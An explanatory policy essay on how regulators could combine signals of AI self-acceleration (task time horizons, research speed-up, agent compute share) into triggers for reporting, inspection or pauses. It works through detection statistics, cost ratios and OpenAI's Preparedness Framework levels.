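# Rules for combining several signals into one trigger for AI self-acceleration

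## The signals of AI self-acceleration and the rules that combine them

AI self-acceleration is a rise in the pace of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research and development. The companies that build the most capable models already use AI systems for much of the work of writing code and running experiments, and each new model can do more of the work of building the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the far end of this process, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Self-acceleration starts well before that, once progress is faster than it would be if people did the research alone.

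*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI self-acceleration as a loop. Better AI systems enlarge a developer's effective research workforce, because they handle more kinds of task, work faster and run in many copies, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. Several things slow the loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power ("compute") and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time (a large training run can last three months or more). Much of the debate about whether progress would still speed up once AI does all of the research concerns r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research labour to more than offset the growing difficulty of further progress, and the pace increases. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and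 below 1 progress slows. The historical estimates the paper cites put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. These estimates rest on limited data and a simplified model, so they show only that a runaway loop is plausible.

Governments and companies care about AI self-acceleration because the safeguards that keep AI in check do not speed up with it. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, people could lose track of how their own systems were built, and one company or state could become too powerful for the institutions that restrain it. Such progress would also outpace ordinary policymaking, so Chan and colleagues want preparations made beforehand. One such preparation is a trigger, a rule fixed in advance for deciding when to act based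 on the signals. A signal is one measurement that bears on self-acceleration.

The action that a trigger starts can be mild or severe. It might be a duty to report more figures to a government or an auditor. It might be inspection, perhaps by permanent inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at reactors. Or it might be a limit on development itself, such as a cap on how far capabilities may rise in a given period or an order to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Requiring reports too early creates some extra paperwork, while halting research too early prevents months of useful work, so there is no reason to expect the same rule to suit both.

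Some researchers doubt that such a rule can work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) ask what value of any metric would indicate excessive risk, and point out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automated research without thresholds for triggering limits. They also quote a researcher from a survey of 25, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Experts also disagree about how AI research works. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, their starting assumptions differed so much that new data might not lead them to agree.

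These objections apply most strongly to a trigger that relies on one number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using several metrics, because none tracks automation perfectly but each can make up for weaknesses in the others. The running example uses three signals: coding and research capability, research speed-up, and agent compute share.

### Coding and research capability

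The simplest capability signal is a test score, the share of a fixed set of programming or research tasks that an AI system completes. Scores have a ceiling, and good models reach it quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method.

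It works as follows. METR hires software, machine learning and security professionals to attempt each task, and takes the (geometric) average time of those who succeed. AI agents, meaning models equipped with tools and left to work through many steps, then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

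p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b), so if b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. Because both horizons come from the same curve, requiring both in a trigger provides much less than two separate pieces of evidence.

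People often misread this measure. An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone, and the agent usually finishes far sooner. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code.

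The time horizon is an imprecise signal for a trigger. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A ten-hour threshold would fall well inside that interval. The trend is much more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results support setting thresholds on how fast the horizon grows, or at least setting horizon thresholds far from the current estimate.

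By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The update of November 20, 2026 responded to this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on the capabilities that bear on AI research, and the rest of the title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

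The split between coding tasks and judgment tasks matters because developers train models heavily on work that a computer can check, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. Models could easily cross the thresholds for coding and judgment years apart, even though both would be called research capability.

Capability is the most public of the three signals, since anyone with access to a model can test it, though outsiders see it late when a company uses a model internally before release. It is also a leading signal, because a system has to be able to do research before it can speed research up. Capability can be high without self-acceleration when test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies, and found the benchmark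 figures many times longer. Measured capability can also be low during self-acceleration, because a model with poor judgment may fail the open-ended tests while people supply the judgment and AI does everything else. Anthropic argues that this arrangement alone would compound, because most progress in AI comes from incremental work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

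### Research speed-up

Research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI doing the research. A value of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a value of 2 means a year now brings progress that would otherwise have taken two. Of the three signals, it is the closest to what the trigger is meant to detect. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the same company doing the same year's work without AI.

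In practice, an assessor compares the current pace with an earlier one and then argues about what caused the difference. AI companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check the conclusions. METR reports that even with full access, much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

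The signal lags because a change of pace shows only after months of progress. It can be high without self-acceleration if a company has bought more chips and the assessor credits AI with the gain. Self-acceleration can also go undetected if growth in compute slows just as AI's contribution rises, because the pace then looks unchanged from last year even though it would have dropped without AI.

Research speed-up is easy to confuse with the productivity of individual researchers, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend five weeks thinking and writing code, and experiments run on the company's chips for the other five. If AI makes the researchers ten times faster, their part shrinks to half a week and the project takes 5.5 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast researchers, the experiments would still take five weeks, so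 the speed-up can never exceed 2.

That example is too rigid, because faster researchers can also make better use of scarce experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for this by assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the rate.

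Algorithms are only part of AI progress, because capabilities also grow with training compute. If s is the growth from algorithms and c is the growth from training compute, doubling the total while c stays constant requires s to rise to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old value. If s and c start out equal, algorithms must improve three times as fast, which by the square-root rule requires labour to speed up ninefold. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easy ideas have gone, but warns that the true figure could be well above or below that.

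So a threshold of "2x" can be modest or extraordinary, depending on which quantity it refers to. Productivity is also hard to measure. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure. One difficulty is that people with AI take on different tasks, including some that were not worth doing before. An engineer may finish such a task twenty times faster but add very little value.

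### Agent compute share

Agent compute share is the fraction of a developer's computing power used to run AI agents that do research work. The rest goes to training models, running experiments and serving customers. If agents are replacing human research labour, this share should grow.

The developer can read this number off its own systems if it labels its jobs consistently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, recommends compute distribution as one of the metrics to report confidentially to governments, and says third parties could feasibly estimate it from public sources. An outside estimate will be coarse, because chips running research agents look much the same from outside as chips running a customer's chatbot.

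The share of compute that agents use rises after their capabilities improve and before any effect on progress, because companies put agents to work once they are capable enough. The share can be high without self-acceleration if agents use compute on duplicated or worthless experiments. Self-acceleration can also happen while the share is low, if agents become so efficient that a few chips can do a large amount of research labour. If the share falls after an efficiency gain, self-acceleration could therefore be increasing.

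### Four rules and two kinds of floor

Each signal gets a threshold, and a rule turns the readings into one decision. The trigger fires under an any-of rule when at least one signal passes its threshold, and under an all-of rule only when every signal does. Both are special cases of a k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of the n signals to pass, with k equal to 1 for any-of and n for all-of. A weighted index instead puts the signals on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them, and the trigger fires when the total passes its own threshold.

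The index is compensatory, meaning a high value on one signal can make up for a low value on another. The other rules are non-compensatory. A two-of-three rule can still trigger when one signal is below its threshold, but a signal at twice its threshold counts no more than one just above it.

A hard floor is a level on a single signal that decides the outcome regardless of the other signals. A firing floor sets off the trigger when the signal reaches it, while a blocking floor prevents the trigger from firing until the signal reaches it. An any-of rule amounts to a firing floor on every signal, and an all-of rule amounts to a blocking floor on every signal. Designers can also add either kind of floor to a k-of-n rule or an index.

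In an invented example, a company's best model has a 50% time horizon of 60 hours, against a threshold of 40. The company's research speed-up is 1.6, against a threshold of 2, and its agent compute share is 18%, against a threshold of 20%. The index divides each reading by its threshold, which gives 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and averages the three with equal weight. The trigger fires if the result reaches 1.

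| Rule | Working | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | Task length passes | Fires |
| Two-of-three | Only one signal passes | Does not fire |
| All-of | Two signals fall short | Does not fire |
| Weighted index | (1.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 1.07 | Fires |
| Weighted index with a blocking floor: speed-up of at least 1.75 | Index passes, but 1.6 is below the floor | Does not fire |
| Two-of-three with a firing floor: task length of 50 hours | Only one signal passes, but 60 hours is above the floor | Fires |

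The company is the same in every row. The index fires because a long task horizon makes up for the shortfall in the other two signals. Whether it should fire depends on choices, such as the weights, that are hard to defend in detail. With a weight of 0.6 on research speed-up and 0.2 on each of the other signals, the total drops to 0.96, below the threshold.

The common scale is just as open to dispute. Dividing by the threshold counts a doubled horizon as twice as much evidence. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. With a horizon of 120 hours, the equal-weight index would fire even if AI made no difference to the company's pace and the company ran no research agents (3.0, 0.5 and 0 average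 to 1.17).

A blocking floor on research speed-up rules out that absurd case, but the outcome then depends on the number that arrives last and is hardest for outsiders to check. An all-of rule has the same drawback in a stronger form, since it cannot fire until the slowest signal reaches its threshold. A firing floor on task length acts early and on public evidence, but anything that makes a test score misleading can also make the trigger wrong.

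### Hits, false alarms and missed warnings

Two probabilities describe how well a signal or a trigger works. The hit rate is the probability that it fires when self-acceleration is under way:

hit rate = P(fires | self-acceleration)

One minus the hit rate is the rate of missed warnings. The false alarm rate is the probability that it fires when self-acceleration is not under way:

false alarm rate = P(fires | no self-acceleration)

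Both need a decision about what counts as "under way", for instance a true research speed-up of at least 2. The true speed-up has to be kept separate from the measured one. In the invented case, if AI had in fact doubled the company's pace, the estimate of 1.6 was too low, and the two-of-three and all-of rules would have missed a warning. If the true figure was 1.1, the any-of rule and the plain index would have raised a false alarm.

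A false alarm rate of 10% means that the trigger fires in 10% of the periods without self-acceleration, not that 10% of alarms are false. If such periods far outnumber those with self-acceleration, most alarms can be false even under a rule with a low false alarm rate and a high hit rate.

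## How the four rules perform on the same three signals

A designer who knows the hit rate and false alarm rate of each signal can calculate the same two rates for any rule that combines them. Nobody knows these rates for AI self-acceleration, because there have been too few cases to measure them. The example below therefore uses illustrative rates to show how the rules behave and how much the best choice of rule depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm does.

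### Three equally reliable signals

Suppose a regulator reviews an AI company every quarter and checks three signals: coding and research capability, research speed-up, and agent compute share. In each review, each signal has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. The signals are independent both when self-acceleration is under way and when it is not, meaning that in either case, whether one signal fires doesn't change the chance that the others do.

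Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give formulas for combining medical tests that work for any yes/no signals. If the three signals fire with probabilities q1, q2 and q3, the trigger fires with these probabilities:

any-of: 1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)(1 − q3)

two-of-three: q1q2 + q1q3 + q2q3 − 2q1q2q3

all-of: q1q2q3

Putting in the signals' hit rates gives the trigger's hit rate, and putting in their false alarm rates gives its false alarm rate. The any-of rule fires unless all three signals are off. During self-acceleration, that happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the hit rate is 0.992. Without self-acceleration, the probability is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the false alarm rate is 0.271. For two-of-three, the hit rate is 3 × 0.64 − 2 × 0.512 = 0.896 and the false alarm rate is 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.028. For all-of,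 the two rates are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.1³ = 0.001. With equal weights, a weighted index of yes/no signals is a count of the signals that are on, so here it gives the same results as one of these three rules.

How far to believe an alarm also depends on the prior, the probability assigned to self-acceleration before anyone looks at the signals. With a prior of 5%, 1,000 reviews would include about 50 with self-acceleration and 950 without. The any-of rule raises about 50 correct alarms and 257 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Two-of-three raises about 45 correct alarms and 27 false ones. All-of raises about 26 correct alarms and one false one but misses the other 24 cases.

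| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Any-of | 0.992 | 0.271 | 16% |
| Two-of-three | 0.896 | 0.028 | 63% |
| All-of | 0.512 | 0.001 | 96% |

Two-of-three beats a single signal on both rates. The other two rules improve one rate at the expense of the other.

Two-of-three and any-of give different results only in reviews where exactly one signal fires. The probability of this is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096 during self-acceleration and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 without it. A single signal firing is therefore evidence against self-acceleration, because the two signals that didn't fire outweigh the one that did. It lowers the probability of self-acceleration from 5% to 2%. That probability rises to 43% if exactly two signals fire and to 96% if all three do.

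Antibody surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic used both all-of and any-of rules. Böttcher and colleagues list one in Vienna that required positive results on all three tests and one in Santiago that required a positive result on any of four. A survey in Norrbotten, Sweden, required two positive results and found antibodies in 1.9% of people. After correcting for the errors of the combined test, Böttcher and colleagues estimated the true figure at 2.5%. An all-of rule usually undercounts because a miss on any one test makes the combined result negative.

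With more signals, any-of and all-of get worse while the rules in between get better. If n signals each fire with probability q, a k-of-n rule fires with probability

Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signals out of n. With ten signals of the same quality as before, the any-of rule has a false alarm rate of 0.65 and the all-of rule has a hit rate of 0.11. Five-of-ten has a hit rate of 0.994 and a false alarm rate of 0.002. So a government that keeps adding signals to an any-of or all-of rule, hoping to make it more reliable, will end up with a trigger that fires constantly or almost never.

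These rates are per review. If errors were independent from one review to the next, quarterly reviews would produce about one false alarm a year under any-of, one every nine years under two-of-three, and one every 250 years under all-of. The all-of rule would also have a 94% chance of detecting real self-acceleration within a year. But errors are rarely independent. A coding test that underrates models in March will probably underrate them in June, so an all-of rule could fail to fire for much longer than a year.

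### The cost of a miss

To choose between the rules, a designer needs to say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss, A the cost of a false alarm, p the prior, H the trigger's hit rate and F its false alarm rate. The expected cost of errors per review is

p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FA

Switching from two-of-three to any-of raises the hit rate by 0.096 and the false alarm rate by 0.243. With a 5% prior, the switch pays only if

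0.05 × 0.096 × M > 0.95 × 0.243 × A

which means that M must be more than about 48 times A. In other words, any-of is better than two-of-three only if a miss costs more than about 48 false alarms. Switching from two-of-three to all-of lowers the hit rate by 0.384 and the false alarm rate by 0.027. It pays only if

0.05 × 0.384 × M < 0.95 × 0.027 × A

so a miss must cost less than about 1.3 false alarms. Between 1.3 and 48, two-of-three is the best of the three rules.

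These break-even points move a lot with the prior:

| Prior | All-of is best if a miss costs less than | Any-of is best if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 false alarms | 251 false alarms |
| 5% | 1.3 false alarms | 48 false alarms |
| 20% | 0.3 false alarms | 10 false alarms |

As AI systems do more of the research, a reasonable prior for self-acceleration should rise, and a rule that suited a 1% prior will become too strict. A trigger written into law would therefore need a review date.

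The break-even points also depend on the signals' error rates, but less strongly. At a 5% prior, if each signal's false alarm rate were 0.2 instead of 0.1, two-of-three would be best for cost ratios between about 5 and 76. If the hit rate were 0.6 instead of 0.8 and the false alarm rate stayed at 0.1, the range would be 1.2 to 16. With both changes, it would be about 4 to 25. Two-of-three is therefore the best choice for any cost ratio between 5 and 16 in these three cases and with the original rates. The share of two-of-three alarms that are correct is less stable, falling from 63% to 31% when each signal's false alarm rate doubles.

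The same calculation can show what a proposed rule implies. A government that puts the prior at 5% and requires all three signals for a duty to report is acting as if a missed case of self-acceleration does less harm than 1.3 unnecessary reports, which hardly anyone who wants a trigger believes.

Doctors face the same trade-off. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, worked it out for several diseases, taking into account the cost and harm of the tests. For a patient with a 2% chance of colorectal cancer, the best rule depends on the ratio of the benefit of treating a sick patient to the harm of treating a healthy one. If the ratio is below 2.33, doctors should treat only if a stool blood test, a stool DNA test and a colonoscopy are all positive. Between 2.33 and 20, positive results on both stool tests are enough. Above 20, a positive stool blood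 test is enough.

### Signals with unequal error rates

The three signals are unlikely to be equally reliable. In the following rates, which are again invented, coding gives the most false alarms and speed-up, which lags, gives the most misses.

| Signal | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio if it fires | Likelihood ratio if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 1/12 |
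| Speed-up | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 1/2.4 |
| Compute share | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 1/2.7 |

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if self-acceleration is under way, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. When the coding signal fires, the ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. When it does not fire, the ratio is 0.05/0.60, or 1/12. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A 5% prior means odds of 1 to 19.

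A poor coding score is strong evidence that self-acceleration has not started, but a good score is only weak evidence that it has. If the probability of self-acceleration starts at 5%, a good score, which makes the coding signal fire, raises it only to 11%, while a poor score lowers it to 0.4%. The speed-up signal is more informative when it fires, which raises the probability from 5% to 39%. If it doesn't fire, the probability falls only to 2%.

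Two blood tests for prostate cancer differ in the same way. Free-to-total PSA detects 91% of cancers but also flags 60% of men without cancer, so its negative results are more useful than its positive ones. The hK2 test detects only 51% of cancers but flags only 22% of men without cancer, so its positive results are more useful.

The best way to combine such evidence is to fire when the likelihood ratio of everything observed is above a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, no rule with an equal or lower false alarm rate has a higher hit rate. For independent signals, the combined likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each signal adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

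Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, applied this idea to surveillance and communications systems in which several detectors each make a yes/no decision. Earlier work had treated the detection problem without designing the step that combines the decisions. Their rule weights each decision by the reliability of the detector and compares the total with a threshold. If the aim is to minimise the expected cost of errors, the trigger should fire when

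log LR1 + log LR2 + log LR3 > log[((1 − p)/p) × (A/M)]

where LR1, LR2 and LR3 are the likelihood ratios of the three results. With a 5% prior, this amounts to firing when the product of the three ratios is greater than 19 divided by the number of false alarms that a miss is worth.

For example, suppose the coding and speed-up signals fire and compute share does not. In natural logarithms the sum is 0.87 + 2.48 − 0.98 = 2.37, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10.7. If a miss costs 5 false alarms, the ratio has to be greater than 19/5 = 3.8, so the trigger fires. Three yes/no signals can produce eight patterns:

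| Signals that fire | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of self-acceleration | Fire if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.07% | 1,444 false alarms |
| Compute share | 0.12 | 0.6% | 155 |
| Coding | 0.375 | 1.9% | 51 |
| Speed-up | 0.375 | 1.9% | 51 |
| Coding and compute share | 3.5 | 16% | 5.4 |
| Speed-up and compute share | 3.5 | 16% | 5.4 |
| Coding and speed-up | 10.7 | 36% | 1.8 |
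| All three | 99.8 | 84% | 0.2 |

Suppose one miss is as bad as R false alarms. The best rule then fires on every pattern whose figure in the last column is below R. That rule is "coding or speed-up" when R is 100, "any two" when R is 20, and "coding and speed-up" when R is 5. Compute share makes no difference when R is 100 or 5.

| A miss costs | Best rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
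|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | Coding or speed-up | 0.98 | 0.43 | 11% |
| 20 false alarms | Any two | 0.857 | 0.102 | 31% |
| 5 false alarms | Coding and speed-up | 0.57 | 0.02 | 60% |

So the weighted sum turns into a simple rule that anyone could write in a sentence. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the sum so that each signal that fires adds a weight and a silent signal adds nothing. If m is a signal's miss rate and f its false alarm rate, its weight is

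log[(1 − m)(1 − f) / (mf)]

This gives coding and speed-up the same weight, 3.35, even though they fail in opposite ways, and gives compute share a weight of 2.23. With only three signals, small changes in the weights usually make no difference, because the trigger depends only on which combinations add up to more than the threshold. "Any two" remains the best rule for every cost ratio from 5.4 to 51.

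Sometimes the best rule includes a firing floor. Böttcher and colleagues looked for the best ways to combine three COVID-19 antigen tests, one of which (made by Siemens) had a median false positive rate of zero. One of the best combinations counts a person as infected if the Siemens test is positive or both of the others are, which is a two-of-three rule with a firing floor on the Siemens test. It detects 84.6% of infections, compared with 68.7% for the Siemens test alone, and adds almost no false positives. By the same logic, a self-acceleration signal that almost never gave false alarms should have a firing floor, and one that almost never missed self-acceleration should have a blocking floor.

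The weighted rule is difficult to apply because it needs the signals' error rates. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) states that Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal only when those rates are known and the signals are independent, and that a plain count is equivalent to it only when all signals are equally reliable. Engineers can sometimes learn the rates during operation. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to do this by checking each detector's decisions against the combined decision of the others. That works for a radar network that makes many decisions, but quarterly reviews of an AI company would produce only four decisions a year to learn from.

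A plain count does nearly as well in this example if the designer picks the right number of signals. At a cost ratio of 20, the best rule is itself a plain count. At 100, the best count is any-of, and its expected cost is 8% higher than that of "coding or speed-up". At 5, the best count is two-of-three, and its expected cost is 5% higher than that of "coding and speed-up". Picking the wrong count raises the expected cost far more, to four times that of the best rule for any-of at a cost ratio of 5, and to six times for all-of at 100. Governments should therefore spend more effort on deciding how bad a miss is than on refining the weights.

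A trigger also needs a provision for missing signals. Suppose the rule is "any two" and the company refuses to disclose its compute share. If the regulator counts the missing signal as not having fired, the trigger fires only when both coding and speed-up do, and the hit rate falls from 0.857 to 0.57. The likelihood-ratio rule leaves out the missing signal and recalculates. At a cost ratio of 20, it then fires on either coding or speed-up, though only by a narrow margin. Under "any two", counting the withheld signal as having fired gives the same result. That provision is simple to write into a rule and removes the company's incentive to withhold the figure.

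Signals that share a source tend to be right or wrong together, so combining them helps less than the formulas predict. Three signals that always agreed would be no better than one. In data on nine antibody tests, Böttcher and colleagues found that two tests both detected an infected person about 1.4 times as often as they would if they were independent.

### Choosing the thresholds and the rule together

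The comparison so far has varied the rule but kept each signal's threshold fixed. A designer can also make a trigger stricter or looser by moving the thresholds, and this can offset most of the difference between the rules.

This example assumes that readings from each of the three equally reliable signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average reading is 0 without self-acceleration and 2.12 with it. A threshold of 1.28 then gives each signal the same false alarm rate of 0.1 and hit rate of 0.8 as before. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The table shows the results when the designer adjusts the thresholds so that every rule has the false alarm rate that two-of-three had before.

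| Rule | Threshold on each signal | Each signal's hit rate | Each signal's false alarm rate | Trigger's hit rate | Trigger's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 2.35 | 0.41 | 0.009 | 0.80 | 0.028 |
| Two-of-three | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| All-of | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.028 |

With equal thresholds, the hit rates ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Now they range from 0.80 to 0.90, and all-of catches more cases than any-of. Readers can therefore tell little about how strict a trigger is from the words "any" and "all" unless they know the thresholds. An any-of rule that requires a time horizon of 1,000 hours could easily be stricter than an all-of rule that requires 20. In negotiations, a company could accept a rule that sounds strict and then argue for thresholds that make it ineffective.

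Two-of-three still does best in this example, so the choice of rule matters, but less than it seemed to. Choosing the best rule and thresholds together is harder than choosing either one separately. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, describe the direct method of finding the best thresholds for each sensible rule and comparing the results. A rule is sensible if an extra signal firing can never switch the trigger off. Three yes/no signals allow 256 rules, of which 20 are sensible, including always firing and never firing. Five signals allow 7,581 sensible rules, so the method is practical only for a handful of signals.

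Signals of identical quality sometimes do best with different thresholds, but Viswanathan and Varshney report that using identical thresholds often reduces performance little or not at all. They also report that when both the signals and the thresholds are identical, the best rule is always k-of-n. This supports starting with a simple count and adjusting the thresholds as evidence comes in.

Thresholding also discards how far each reading is above or below the threshold. Averaging the readings themselves, as capability indices do, would raise the hit rate in the bell-curve example to 0.96 at the same false alarm rate.

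### A different rule for each action

A single trigger has to use one fixed weighting of false alarms against misses, but a false alarm does far more harm when it leads to a pause than when it leads to a report. A graded response solves this by using a loose rule for less disruptive actions, such as reports, and a strict rule for more disruptive ones, such as pauses.

With the unequal signals and a 5% prior, suppose that a miss is worth 100 false alarms for a reporting duty, 20 for an inspection and 5 for a pause. These ratios are also illustrative. The earlier calculation then gives the rule for each step:

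| Action | Rule | Fires during self-acceleration | Fires without self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reporting | Coding or speed-up | 98% of reviews | 43% of reviews |
| Inspection | Any two | 86% | 10% |
| Pause | Coding and speed-up | 57% | 2% |

The steps are nested, so any signals that justify a pause also justify an inspection, and any that justify an inspection also justify extra reporting.

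The strict rule for a pause misses 43% of cases of self-acceleration, which would be alarming if it were the only rule. In two thirds of those missed cases the signals still lead to an inspection, and in 95% they lead to extra reporting. These milder steps make a missed pause less harmful, which is another reason to accept a strict rule for pausing. This argument fails if nobody acts on the reports, and officials could easily learn to ignore them because the reporting rule is also triggered in 43% of the reviews without self-acceleration.

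Medicine has used a similar scheme for decades. Böttcher and Felder build on Pauker and Kassirer, who in 1980 derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient is ill. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In their prostate cancer example, Böttcher and Felder put the thresholds at 12% and 63% for a patient whose benefit from treatment if ill is 2.85 times the harm from it if healthy. The best rule loosens as the probability rises within that range. Treatment requires positive results on both blood tests from 12% to 27%, depends only on the PSA test from 27% to 44%, and requires a positive result on either test from 44% to 63%.

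An inspection serves the same purpose as the medical test, giving the regulator better evidence before it decides whether to pause. After "any two" fires, the probability of self-acceleration is 31%. Suppose inspectors then reach an independent verdict with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. If they find self-acceleration, the probability rises to 78%, and if they do not, it falls to 9%. At a cost ratio of 5, a pause is worthwhile above a probability of 1 in 6, or about 17%, so it is worthwhile here only if the inspectors find self-acceleration.

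The order of the checks affects how much work they take but not their accuracy. Under "coding and speed-up", the regulator can check coding first, since it is easier, and stop if that signal has not fired. With these rates, the regulator would need the speed-up assessment in only 43% of reviews, and the trigger would have the same hit rate and false alarm rate as if the regulator had made both checks every time.

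## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: a capability test or an observed speed-up

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published levels of AI research ability at which they promise to act. Of the three signals in the running example, both companies use a test of what an AI system can do and an observed change in the pace of research, but neither uses agent compute share.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

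OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High level and a Critical level for each.

A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then secure the model to a set standard. OpenAI intends this level as preparation for the Critical level, because the safety research and security needed there take a long time to build.

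A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are adequate for such a model.

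The High level is modest by comparison. If the assistant is worth as much as a researcher, research labour doubles. Under Cotra's square-root rule, algorithms then improve about 1.4 times as fast, and if algorithms and training compute contribute equally, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also judges that the level is not too high. But the next threshold is a fivefold speed-up. Between speed-ups of 1.2 and 5 times, OpenAI's levels require no new action unless a superhuman research agent appears first, so the graded response lacks a middle step.

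OpenAI's rule in effect requires either indicator plus the agreement of its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. The group then weighs all the evidence and can find that the model has reached the level, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study. Senior leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Requiring the group's agreement works like a blocking floor. If the indicators catch 90% of cases and the group accepts 80% of the correct alarms, the hit rate drops to 72%.

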